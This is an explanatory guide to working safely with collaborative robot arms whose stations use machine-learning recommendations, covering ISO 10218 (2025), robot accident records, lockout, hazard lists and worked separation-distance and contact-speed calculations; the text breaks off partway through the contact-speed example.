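# Working safely with collaborative robots guided by machine-learning recommendations

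## Robots, recommendations and the people who work with them

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm sold for work near people without a fence. It typically lifts heavy parts, holds awkward ones or tightens screws, while a person beside it does the work that needs dexterity or judgement. Some production lines add a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The model may flag defective parts, propose the worker's next step or change how the arm moves. Setting up such a station safely means keeping the arm from hurting anyone and making sure the worker can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

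Cobots remain a minority of factory robots. *How robots work alongside humans*, a paper from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that they made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that firms installed in 2023, or about 57,000. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots in their workplace in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey.

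### From the fenced robot to the collaborative application

A conventional industrial robot works behind a fence. It moves fast, often with a heavy load, and people stay out until it has stopped. In a collaborative application, the robot, its tool, the workpiece, the task and the surroundings are arranged so that a person and the robot may share a space for at least part of production. *Collaborative robots (COBOTS)*, a guidance page from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, states that such close work by definition makes collision possible, so other technical measures have to replace the missing guards.

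Two of these measures matter most here. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to track the person and stops the robot before contact if the gap becomes too small. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. Both are safety functions, meaning control functions whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury.

The main international text on such installations is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of a standard known as ISO 10218. It deliberately avoids the term "collaborative robot" because "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), from IDEC, a maker of industrial safety devices, quotes the new definitions. A collaborative application contains at least one collaborative task, which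 is any part of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and a person are inside the same safeguarded space. Laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can safeguard a space without a fence, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains.

A single robot arm illustrates the reason for the change. It may need a fence if it has a sharp tool or moves a heavy payload quickly, but none if it does light assembly work at reduced speed. IEEE's *Collaborative robots* gives this example and concludes that the risk assessment has to cover the robot, tool, workpiece and layout together. The load alone can reverse the result of the assessment, as in ISO's contrast between a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues. Rosanne Jessop of the safety firm Pilz points out in Packaging News' *What's in a name?* that even when a robot is fenced, people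 still have to go inside for maintenance and cleaning.

Van der Hoeven (2025) reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the American version of the standard also discourages the word "cobot". The trade still uses it, and the federation's figure of 57,000 depends on it. The federation's definition, which EU-OSHA reproduces, is a robot with power- and force-limiting functions designed for work alongside people. This describes the arm as it leaves the factory, but some of those arms may end up behind fences, and a conventional robot with external sensors can serve in a collaborative application. Someone judging a station should therefore disregard the word "cobot" on a data sheet and ask for the risk assessment of that particular combination of arm, tool, part and layout.

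### Coexistence, cooperation and collaboration

EU-OSHA follows a scheme by the psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues that classifies interactions between people and robots by what the two have in common. In coexistence, they share a workspace but no task, as when a worker passes a mail-delivery robot in a hallway. In cooperation, they pursue the same goal through separate tasks, as when a robot lays out parts for an assembly worker. In collaboration, they also divide the subtasks between them and depend on each other's actions. The usual example is lifting and positioning a heavy object together.

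Other bodies define these terms differently. *Guidelines for safe collaborative robot design and implementation*, from SafeWork NSW, the workplace regulator of New South Wales, distinguishes them by timing. Partners collaborate when they work on a task at the same time and cooperate when they take turns. A robot that lays out parts while the worker is still assembling the last set is therefore cooperating under EU-OSHA's definition but cannot be under SafeWork NSW's. Two people discussing a station should check that they are using the same definitions.

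A "collaborative application" need not involve collaboration in the narrow sense, because ISO's definition depends only on who is inside the safeguarded space. EU-OSHA, citing the robotics federation, reports that a large share of the cobots in use work beside people on independent or sequential jobs. These labels describe how the work fits together, but they are a poor guide to danger because a robot arm can hit someone walking past as hard as someone working with it.

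### Commands and recommendations

A model can affect the work at a station in two ways, and the worker needs a different kind of protection for each.

A command is a model output that changes what the robot does without a worker's decision, such as where the gripper closes, which path the arm takes or how fast it moves. In factory bin picking, for example, a camera points down into a bin of jumbled castings, the model selects a point for the gripper, and the arm goes there without anyone approving the choice. If the grip is bad, the casting may slip out on the way. If the chosen path runs through someone's forearm, the arm hits it unless another safeguard stops the arm first.

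EU-OSHA's *Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier (ID1)*, a case study of a Slovenian factory, shows how much workers' safety can depend on a robot's path and speed. The robot arm lifts parts weighing 2.5 to 3.5 kg off the line 600 to 700 times a day. It holds each part still while a worker inspects it, and puts it on a pallet only after the worker has approved it. The parts are sharp and heavy, so the engineers had to design the arm's paths to keep out of the workers' way. They also had to slow the arm down because it failed the speed and force checks at full capacity. The arm's movements are hard-coded and involve no machine-learning model, but a model that set the path and speed at such a station would control two of the things that protect the worker from harm.

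A recommendation is a model output that a worker sees and can accept or reject. The most familiar kind is a defect flag; others are a proposed next assembly step, a suggested process setting or an alert that a part needs maintenance. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes robot arms that scan the welds and seams of electronic components for cracks, occasionally missing the finest ones or mistaking dust and oil residue for damage. People can often tell the difference, which is the reason to have a person check the result. That person is in the same position whether a learned model or conventional software marked the defects.

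A wrong mark on a screen does harm only when a worker acts on it, by scrapping a good board or passing a cracked one, so the worker's checking matters as much as the accuracy of the marks. Cymek and colleagues measured this checking in a laboratory by having 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half the students worked alone. The others received images in which they believed a robot arm had already marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 had no mark. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3 in the same images. The students were not factory inspectors, and the robot only appeared to photograph the boards, but the result shows how a faulty recommendation can get past a worker's check.

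A recommendation can still lead to injury when a person relies on it. Suppose a model classifies a defective gripper as sound, a technician leaves it in place relying on that result, and a week later the gripper releases a part in mid-swing. EU-OSHA lists defective grippers among the causes of objects flying off at high speed.

A model's output, such as a process setting, is a recommendation if a worker must accept it before it takes effect. If the software applies the setting automatically and only displays it to the worker, it is a command, even if it is labelled a recommendation on screen.

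### Who is involved

The operator works at the station every shift, shares the space with the arm and decides what to do with each recommendation. ISO uses "operator" more broadly, for any working adult allowed near the robot, including people who program or repair it. The maintenance technician looks after the arm, the gripper and the sensors, and may have to reach places that nobody touches during production. The team leader runs the shift, watches the output and is usually the first person an operator asks about a doubtful flag.

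The manufacturer builds the robot arm, and the integrator combines it with a tool, sensors and software to make a working installation. Sometimes one firm does both. In the first part of the standard, ISO (2025) treats the arm as "partly completed machinery" because nobody can say how dangerous it is until it has a tool and a job. ISO calls the firm that runs the installation the "user", which in practice means the employer.

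A safety representative speaks for the workforce on health and safety, unlike the safety engineer, who works on the employer's behalf.

In practice, these roles overlap. In the Slovenian factory, management and the technology department decided to buy a cobot, the automation department chose a preconfigured model from an outside supplier, and the company programmed it itself, in effect acting as its own integrator. The default program covers about 80% of what the line makes, and technical engineers adjust the arm's routines for the rest. ISO notes that a user can also hold any of the other roles, but its list of interested parties has no separate entry for whoever trains a machine-learning model. That could be the integrator, a software supplier or an in-house engineer. Before production starts, the employer should have in writing who it is, and who may stop the robot, override a recommendation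 or restart the line.

### Trust and reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that workers accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. A worker overrides a recommendation by rejecting or correcting it, whether or not doing so is wise. Overriding a recommendation is a separate act from stopping the robot.

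At an inspection station, the absence of a flag is also a recommendation, because it suggests that the board is good. The students who worked after the robot missed an average of 1.7 of the five unmarked defects, an over-reliance rate of 34%. Those who worked alone missed 0.8 of the same five, or 16%. The over-reliance rate includes every missed defect, whatever the reason, so roughly half of it in this experiment was ordinary human error that would have occurred anyway.

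Trust is how far a worker believes that the model will get things right, while reliance is what the worker does with a particular board. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires counting decisions. EU-OSHA warns that too much trust may lead to over-reliance and reduced vigilance, and that too little, which false alarms or malfunctions can cause, may lead to anxiety, distraction and resistance to the technology. But reliance can easily differ from trust. An operator who thinks the model is hopeless may accept all its flags because there is no time to check them, and one who admires it may inspect every board because the procedure requires it. A survey showing that staff trust the system is therefore no evidence that they use it well.

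### An invented example station

The station described here is hypothetical. Its figures come from no factory; they are there to make calculations concrete.

A robot arm with 15 kg of moving mass carries a 2 kg load and presents 1,000 circuit boards a shift to a worker. Twenty of the boards are defective. A model flags 19 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 good boards. The worker decides on every board, flagged or not. The worker also reaches into the robot's area 60 times an hour, so the robot arm could touch the worker's hand on 480 occasions in an eight-hour shift. The model only makes recommendations in this example. If it could adjust the arm's path or speed, it would also be issuing commands.

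| Invented station, one shift | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Good boards | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 950 boards out of 1,000, yet 49 of its 68 flags, or about seven in ten, are false alarms. Because defects are rare, the 5% of 980 good boards that it wrongly flags (49) outnumber the 95% of 20 bad boards that it catches (19). The worker therefore sees, correctly, that most flags are mistakes.

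A worker who accepts every recommendation has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero. The line scraps 49 good boards and ships one defective one. If a worker has stopped looking and passes every board, all 20 defective boards leave the factory, yet both rates are 2%, which looks excellent. This worker accepts only one of the 50 wrong recommendations (the missed defect) and rejects only 19 of the 950 right ones.

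Both rates look low because they combine flagged and unflagged boards. The 931 good, unflagged boards make up most of the 950 right recommendations, so rejecting the 19 correct flags barely raises the under-reliance rate. The 49 false alarms make up most of the 50 wrong recommendations, and a worker who passes every board rejects all 49 without looking, so accepting the one missed defect barely raises the over-reliance rate. Anyone calculating these rates should separate flagged boards from unflagged ones. This worker rejected all 19 right recommendations among the flagged boards, an under-reliance rate of 100%, and accepted the only wrong recommendation among the unflagged boards, an over-reliance rate of 100%.

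## What accident records show about the hazards

An employer setting up a collaborative station needs to list the ways it could hurt someone, and past injuries are a good place to start because they include situations nobody planned for. Most of the deaths on record involved traditional industrial robots rather than cobots, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds of an injury at a collaborative station, but they show which jobs bring people within reach of a moving arm.

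A robot arm can hit or trap someone. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) credits this distinction to a 1986 work by Jones and describes trapping as catching a worker between the robot and a fixed object, such as a machine or a cage wall. The layout of a workspace can create a trap, as it did in an early American death. According to *Robotics*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the back of the robot pinned the worker against a steel "safety pole".

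### Deaths and severe injuries in the United States

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots, identified from a national census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths (83%) and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person.

The descriptions of 24 deaths (59%) mention maintenance. Seventeen of these give the type of work, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne treats these counts as minimums, so the real share may well be higher. Descriptions became more detailed over the years, and they mention maintenance for 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards, compared with 8 of the 19 before that.

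Some of the deaths that US investigators examined happened during ordinary tasks. One worker was on top of a robot at an injection moulding machine, looking for maintenance tools, when the machine started its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted. In both cases the machine still had power and nobody had locked it off.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. They identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022:

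| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

Employers must file such a report after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The data therefore include severed fingertips but usually omit badly bruised hands, which makes amputations look more typical of robot injuries than they are. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. At the invented station, a worker puts a hand into the robot's area 480 times a shift, and a sensor that detects a person standing there could still miss the hand.

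### What "collaborative" means in the Ohio claims

The largest collection of injuries comes from Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They found 1,076 claims and classed 815 of them (75.7%) as collaborative, which does not mean that cobots caused three-quarters of the injuries.

Two reviewers read the one-to-three-sentence description of each claim, and a third looked at those they disagreed on. They classed a claim as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding, citing the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 for the definition, although conventional robots were doing such jobs long before cobots existed. The series begins in 2001, before cobots were on sale, and the yearly number of claims fell by about half over the period, so the early years make up a large share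 of the total.

The study's other classifications also show how little the descriptions contained. At least 150 claims involved a robot in a cage, and for 590 the reviewers could not tell whether there was a cage. Only 34 claims were classified as "autonomous or automatic", including one in which a driverless vehicle ran over a worker's hand. The 75.7% is best read as the share of claims in which someone was working with a robot on one of the listed kinds of job, and it does not measure how dangerous cobots are.

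About 85% of the claims involved medical care only, with no more than seven days off work. Workers had open wounds in 328 claims and bruises in 304. An object or piece of equipment struck the worker in 301 claims, the worker bumped into one in 165, and equipment caught or squeezed the worker in 144.

Many of the other injuries had little to do with a moving arm. Overexertion and similar strains account for 222 claims, including back pain from lifting robot components and repeatedly loading parts. Another 114 were slips, trips and falls. In at least 202 claims the robot had no power, so no system for stopping it would have prevented the injury.

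The average fall cost $21,498, nearly three times the average for all claims, but five falls in construction account for roughly half of the total cost of falls. The Ohio averages are therefore a poor guide to what a fall on a production line would cost, though employers should still list loose cables and awkward lifting as hazards.

Suresh and colleagues also found 98 claims from temporary agency workers in manufacturing, and 22 from janitors and cleaners. A hazard list that covers only the trained operator would leave out both groups.

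### What people were doing at the time

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Operators were caught or crushed in 191 cases (52%), and 134 (36%) were collisions. In Ohio, only 13% of claims involved being caught or compressed. The two collections differ in what they include, and Ohio's has many minor cuts and bruises, so the gap does not show that Korean robots are more likely to crush people.

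Hands and fingers were injured most often, with 113 cases (31%), followed by the head and face with 90 and the neck, shoulders and chest with 83. People also lean into a robot's path to see what is going on, although fingers may dominate the American reports of severe injuries.

Of the Korean accidents, 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. Lee and colleagues explain that the accidents during operation involved abnormal jobs. Workers were removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly, checking that products were in good order, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Layne counted clearing a jam as maintenance, while Lee and colleagues seem to have put much the same work under operation. The maintenance figures, 43% of Korean accidents and 59% of American deaths, therefore cover different kinds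 of work, and comparing them requires looking at the jobs in each category.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents (64%) to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which a worker went into a dangerous place or reached a dangerous part. That label is of limited use for prevention. Suppose stopping the robot properly means a ten-minute restart, and a worker reaches in to pull out a scrap of plastic while the arm is waiting. The behaviour is unsafe, but the employer can change the restart time. Lee and colleagues suggest heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines as reasons for such behaviour.

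The same authors examined three risk assessments from large Korean electronics companies. One covered a line where a worker and a robot handled camera modules less than two metres apart with no barrier between them. It listed 27 hazards, of which 21 were mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic. None of the three assessments considered deadlines, staffing or how the work was organised. Three assessments are far too few to describe Korean industry, but it is easy to check other assessments for the same omission.

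### What the records cannot show

None of these collections gives an injury rate per robot-hour, which would require knowing how many hours robots ran with people nearby. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate claims per worker, because they lacked reliable employee counts for some employers. They suggest that better safety standards may have helped reduce claims, but claims could also have fallen because fewer people were working near robots.

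Accident counts alone cannot show how much riskier maintenance is than operation, because the hours spent on each are missing. In a hypothetical case where Korean workers spent 5% of their time near robots on maintenance and 95% on operation, leaving installation aside, the 43% of accidents that happened during maintenance would imply a risk per hour about 18 times as high as during operation. If maintenance took up 20% of the time, the ratio would be under four. A higher risk during maintenance is plausible in either case.

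Researchers also have trouble finding the accidents. Claims Journal (2019) quotes NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, on the lack of standard codes for robot-related injuries. Without codes, researchers search written descriptions for words such as "robot" or "cobot" and then read the results. In Ohio, the search produced 2,399 possible claims, fewer than half of which involved a robot. Such searches also miss any accident whose description mentions only "the machine". Layne believes the count of 41 deaths is probably too low for this reason. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* reports that investigators in Washington State also use keyword searches, and argues that a standard classification would help.

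The records contain almost no information about machine learning, and none of the figures above separates accidents in which a model contributed from the rest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006. In most of them, the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect. That description could fit a faulty sensor, an ordinary programming mistake or a path chosen by a learned model.

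The newest accidents in any of these collections date from 2022, so the records cannot show whether a learned controller injured anyone in 2025 or 2026, and they are not evidence that such controllers are safe. To avoid the same gap in its own records, an employer should note after any injury or near miss which version of the model was running, what it output at that moment, and whether a person accepted that output or the robot acted on it directly.

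### Why lockout matters most outside production

Lockout means disconnecting a machine from its sources of energy and locking the switch in the off position, so that nobody can start it while someone is working on it. It also includes releasing or blocking any energy left inside. On a robot, this may be electricity in a capacitor, compressed air in a gripper or tension in a spring.

A cobot that has stopped is usually still switched on. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for its inspectors, describes a monitored stop in which the robot stays still while sensors detect a person in its space. The motors keep their power, and the robot may restart by itself once nobody is there. This type of stop saves time in production, where engineers know what the worker will be doing and can place the sensors to suit. It is much less dependable when a technician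 is crouching behind the arm or working on one of the sensors.

In one accident from the manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Dirt on the reflector had kept the robot still. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent the signal to continue, and the robot struck the worker.

Clearing a jam can have the same effect. At the invented station, a circuit board might get stuck in its holder, leaving the arm waiting for a signal that the holder is empty. The arm looks broken down to the worker, who pulls the board free. A sensor then registers the empty holder, and the arm brings the next board while the worker's hand is still there.

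Another reason to use a lock is that someone else may turn the robot on by accident. The manual also describes a maintenance worker who was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally hit the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. A lock on the switch would have prevented this, but telling the colleague to be careful might not have.

Limits on speed and force, which the next section covers, can make a collision during production less harmful, but they do not replace lockout. The people who set these limits assumed a particular tool, load and way of working. A technician servicing the robot may have removed a cover or switched off a safeguard, and may have their head where an operator would never put it.

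The Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* reports that people in the industry cannot agree on what counts as lockout or when they have to use it. OSHA's rule covers servicing and maintenance, and a limited set of activities during operation. Before production starts, the employer should put in writing whether each task requires lockout and what counts as lockout for it, instead of leaving the decision to the worker who finds the first jam. The isolating switch should also be close to the station, because workers are more likely to skip a ten-minute lockout for a ten-second job.

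Some work needs the power on, such as teaching an arm a new path or diagnosing faults that only show up when it moves. For these jobs OSHA calls for manual mode, with the robot moving no faster than 250 mm per second. The worker holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, which people may do when frightened. Even at 250 mm per second, an arm closes a 10 cm gap in 0.4 seconds, so the person teaching it should keep their hands out of narrow spaces.

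### A hazard list for the example station

OSHA recommends listing the tasks first and then the hazards of each. The table does this for the invented station, but a real list would be longer.

| Task | What could happen | Similar cases on record | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | The arm hits or traps a hand during one of the 480 reaches; the gripper drops a board; the worker strains their back or trips on a cable | Finger amputations in the US reports; strains and falls in Ohio | Limits on speed, force and distance; a gripper that keeps its hold if power fails; a clear floor and less lifting |
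| Clearing a jam | The arm starts again when the stuck board comes free | Korean workers removing material from a robot that they had not properly stopped | Lockout, with the switch within easy reach |
| Cleaning | A clean sensor signals the robot to continue | The service worker and the reflector | Lockout, even if the sensor stands outside the robot's area |
| Teaching | The arm moves in an unexpected direction and traps a hand against the bench | OSHA's example of a robot that struck a worker during programming | Manual mode, low speed, and an enabling device in the hands of the person inside |
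| Maintenance | A colleague restores the power; the gripper closes on air left in the line | The maintenance worker and the power switch | Lockout, release of stored energy, and a test of the safety functions before restarting |

The next step is to judge how severe each injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. If the station jams twice a shift, the worker reaches in 240 times as often for production as to clear jams. Production deserves attention for that reason, but a rare job can still be the most likely to kill someone, as 12 of Layne's cases suggest.

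The people who do each job should help write the list. The maintenance technician knows which covers come off, and the night-shift operator knows which jams people clear without stopping the arm. For every row, they should also ask why someone might skip the safe method, since this was missing from the three Korean assessments. The list should include jobs unrelated to the robot, such as changing a lamp above it, and people who may never have been trained on it, such as a cleaner or an agency worker on a first shift.

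Copying the list to a second station is risky even if the equipment is identical, because one arm may stand in the open and the other beside a wall it could trap someone against. The list also needs revising when the model's role changes. At the invented station, the model only flags boards, so it does not appear in the table. If the employer later lets the model choose the arm's path or speed, the team has to go through every row again, because people near the arm may no longer be able to predict where it will move.

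## Setting safe speeds, forces and distances

A hazard list shows where the arm could hit or trap someone. For each place, the integrator has to decide how fast the arm may move, how hard it may press and how near a person may come before it stops. The rules for these decisions are in ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot arm and its controls, and mainly concerns manufacturers. Employers are most likely to need Part 2, because it covers the finished installation.

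Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration, and some employers are integrators without knowing it. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group and works for the cobot maker Universal Robots, notes in Machine Design that many firms buy equipment, put it together themselves and may think that Part 2 does not apply to them. The Slovenian factory that programmed its own arm would count as an integrator.

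### What changed in 2025

The 2011 edition did not address collaborative robotics, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). In 2016, ISO published a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on force, pressure and speed when people and robots interact. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that Part 2 adopted the core methods for contact unchanged, so a supplier's contact calculation is not out of date merely because it cites ISO/TS 15066.

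The new edition also spells out requirements that readers of the old one had to infer. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, compared with just a few in 2011. Each function needs a certain reliability, which engineers express as a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). The 2011 edition demanded level d across the board. The 2025 edition sets a default for each function, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these examples from Part 2:

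| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous machine functions when someone presses the button | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions linked to a protective device, such as a laser scanner | d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when the person inside lets go of the switch or squeezes it hard | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm per second | d |

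The emergency stop has the lowest level, probably because it is a backup that depends on a person noticing the danger and reaching the button. A protective stop has to work by itself every time someone comes too close. A station that relies on its emergency stop to protect the worker therefore lacks the more important safeguard, a protective stop.

An integrator may depart from a default level, but this requires a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. IBF Solutions describes the list of levels as an informative annex, which means it is guidance. But the contents page of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, which makes it part of the requirements. An employer who finds a level below the default should ask for the reasons in writing.

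According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) in *New standards for industrial robots*, one way for a robot's safety function to qualify for level d is to have a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 in ten million per hour. That limit is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous running. The figure covers faults in the control system, but a stop function that works correctly still won't protect people if someone has placed the scanner too close to the arm.

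### Robot classes

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Ferraro and colleagues, who work for Inail, Italy's insurer for occupational accidents, list the conditions for Class I:

- the moving parts of the arm weigh no more than 10 kg
- the tool cannot travel faster than 250 mm per second
- the arm cannot press with more than 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes

A robot must meet all of these limits through its construction, and limits set in software do not count. Every other robot is in Class II, which IBF Solutions expects to include the vast majority of robots. The arm at the invented station has 15 kg of moving mass, so it is in Class II at any speed.

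The safety functions of a Class I robot need only level b, which a single control channel without any self-monitoring can reach. A buyer may not expect this to limit safety functions that also rely on other equipment. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a stop that relies on a Class I robot at level b and a gripper at level c. If both must work for the stop to succeed, the combination reaches only level b. When the risk assessment requires a higher level, the integrator has to improve the robot's part of the function or add a separate safeguard outside the robot.

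The class describes only the bare arm. OSHA warns its inspectors that robots with payloads as low as 3 kg may look harmless yet work in very dangerous applications. For example, a small, slow arm could burn someone if it is holding a hot soldering iron.

### Legal standing in Europe and the United States

An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract gives it force. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts legal weight in the European Union on 7 September 2026 by adding them to the list of harmonised standards for machinery. Authorities presume that a machine built to a listed standard meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers. The same decision repeals the list from 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. A firm that receives a station after that date should ask its supplier which standards provide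 this presumption under the new regulation.

The American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Its first two parts adopt the two parts of ISO 10218, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *New ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 American National Standard for Industrial Robot Safety Now Available* (2025). The third part has no ISO counterpart. American and Canadian experts developed it to cover the duties of users, who in practice are employers, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026). This part completed the 403-page document in October 2025.

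No US federal regulation deals specifically with industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and lockout, and on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause sets no limits for contact force or separation distance. R15.06 can still matter in an inspection, because a published standard is evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. Even an employer who has never read R15.06 would find it hard to argue that a crushed hand was unforeseeable. OSHA's manual lists ANSI and ISO standards alongside the agency's own.

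### Three ways of sharing a space

The 2025 edition recognises three capabilities for collaborative applications, which an integrator can use separately or together.

In hand-guided control, the worker leads the arm by hand, which suits jobs such as steering a heavy part into position. The worker may need the same kind of three-position enabling device used for teaching. Ferraro and colleagues note that Class II robots always have one, while the integrator may have to add one to a Class I robot.

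The other two are speed and separation monitoring, which prevents contact, and power and force limiting, which restricts how hard it can be.

ISO/TS 15066 had a fourth method, the monitored stop. ISO no longer counts this as a collaborative capability, although the function still exists under the name "monitored standstill".

Hand guiding would not suit the hypothetical station, because the arm has to present the boards by itself. Speed and separation monitoring alone would stop the arm each time the worker reached in. If every stop and restart took three seconds, 480 reaches would take up 24 minutes a shift. Power and force limiting alone would keep the arm slow even when nobody was nearby. A sensible design could therefore let the arm move quickly while the worker is away and slow it to a safe contact speed when someone approaches. This design requires both of the calculations below.

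### Calculating the separation distance

Suppose a sensor detects someone walking straight towards the arm while the arm is moving straight towards them. The gap between them keeps shrinking until the arm has stopped. The minimum separation distance has to cover everything that closes the gap in that time, plus an allowance for what the sensor misses or misjudges:

S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + a

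Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time of the sensor and controls, t_s the time the robot takes to stop once it starts braking, d_s the distance it covers while braking, and a the allowances. With plausible values for the invented station, the terms are:

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person's approach until the arm has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
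| The arm's travel before it starts braking | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The arm's travel while braking | Stopping distance | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | Reach past the sensor's edge and errors in position | 0.25 m |
| Minimum separation distance | Sum | 1.14 m |

The person's approach distance includes the braking time because people keep walking while the robot brakes. The arm's braking distance is a separate term because the arm is slowing down. If it slows evenly from 1.0 m/s to zero over 0.3 seconds, its average speed is 0.5 m/s and it covers 0.15 m. The allowances cover the distance a hand may reach into the protected area before the sensor detects it, and the position errors of both the sensor and the robot's controls.

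More than half of the total comes from the person's movement, so delays increase it substantially. If detection takes another 0.2 seconds, the person and the arm both continue at full speed and close a further (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.52 m, which raises the minimum distance to 1.66 m. The extra delay might come from a slower camera, a busy network, a filter that waits for several detections in a row to avoid false stops, or learned detection of people, which the next section covers.

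Forgetting to move the boundary after such a change defeats the safeguard. Excluding the allowances, the gap between the person and the arm would shrink by 1.41 m before the arm stopped. With the boundary still at 1.14 m, they could collide while the arm was moving, even if the sensor was perfectly accurate.

Slowing the arm reduces the distance in several ways. At 0.5 m/s, with the same braking force, the arm would stop in 0.15 seconds and travel about 0.04 m while braking. The total would fall to 0.74 m.

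The result also depends on the assumed speed of the person. A hand can move faster than a walking body, which matters when the worker is already standing at the bench. If the person is assumed to move at 2.0 m/s, the original calculation gives 1.30 m. For a real station, the integrator has to use the calculation in Annex L of Part 2, which ISO marks as normative. Whoever checks it should ask where each number came from, especially the reaction time, which has to cover the whole chain from the sensor to the brakes.

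No distance protects people from every collision. Zanella and colleagues give the example of someone suddenly running into a stationary robot. The formula ensures only that the arm has stopped by the time a person moving no faster than the assumed speed could reach it.

### Calculating a speed for contact

Where contact is possible, the integrator needs to know how fast the arm can be moving when it hits someone without exceeding the force limit. ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, connected by a spring that represents the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from this model step by step.

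The first step uses conservation of momentum. Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg moves at 1 m/s and hits a 1 kg body part that is free to move away. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both are moving at 0.75 m/s, which is when the tissue is most compressed.

The next step is to find the energy in the tissue. Before the collision, the robot had 1.5 joules of kinetic energy. At the moment of greatest compression, the robot and the body part together have 1.125 joules. The remaining 0.375 joules have gone into compressing the tissue. In general, for a robot of mass m_R and a body part of mass m_H:

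energy in the tissue = ½ × μ × v², where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

The reduced mass, μ, is always smaller than either of the two masses, and it is close to the lighter mass when the other is much heavier.

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy equal to F² / 2k. The force reaches its limit when the two energies are equal, so ½ × μ × v² = F² / 2k, which rearranges to:

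v = F / √(μk)

To apply this to the invented station, the integrator needs the robot's effective mass. A common simplification counts half of the arm's moving mass plus the whole load, here 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 kg. The example assumes a limit of 280 N for a brief impact, about the weight of 29 kg, and the following values for the body:

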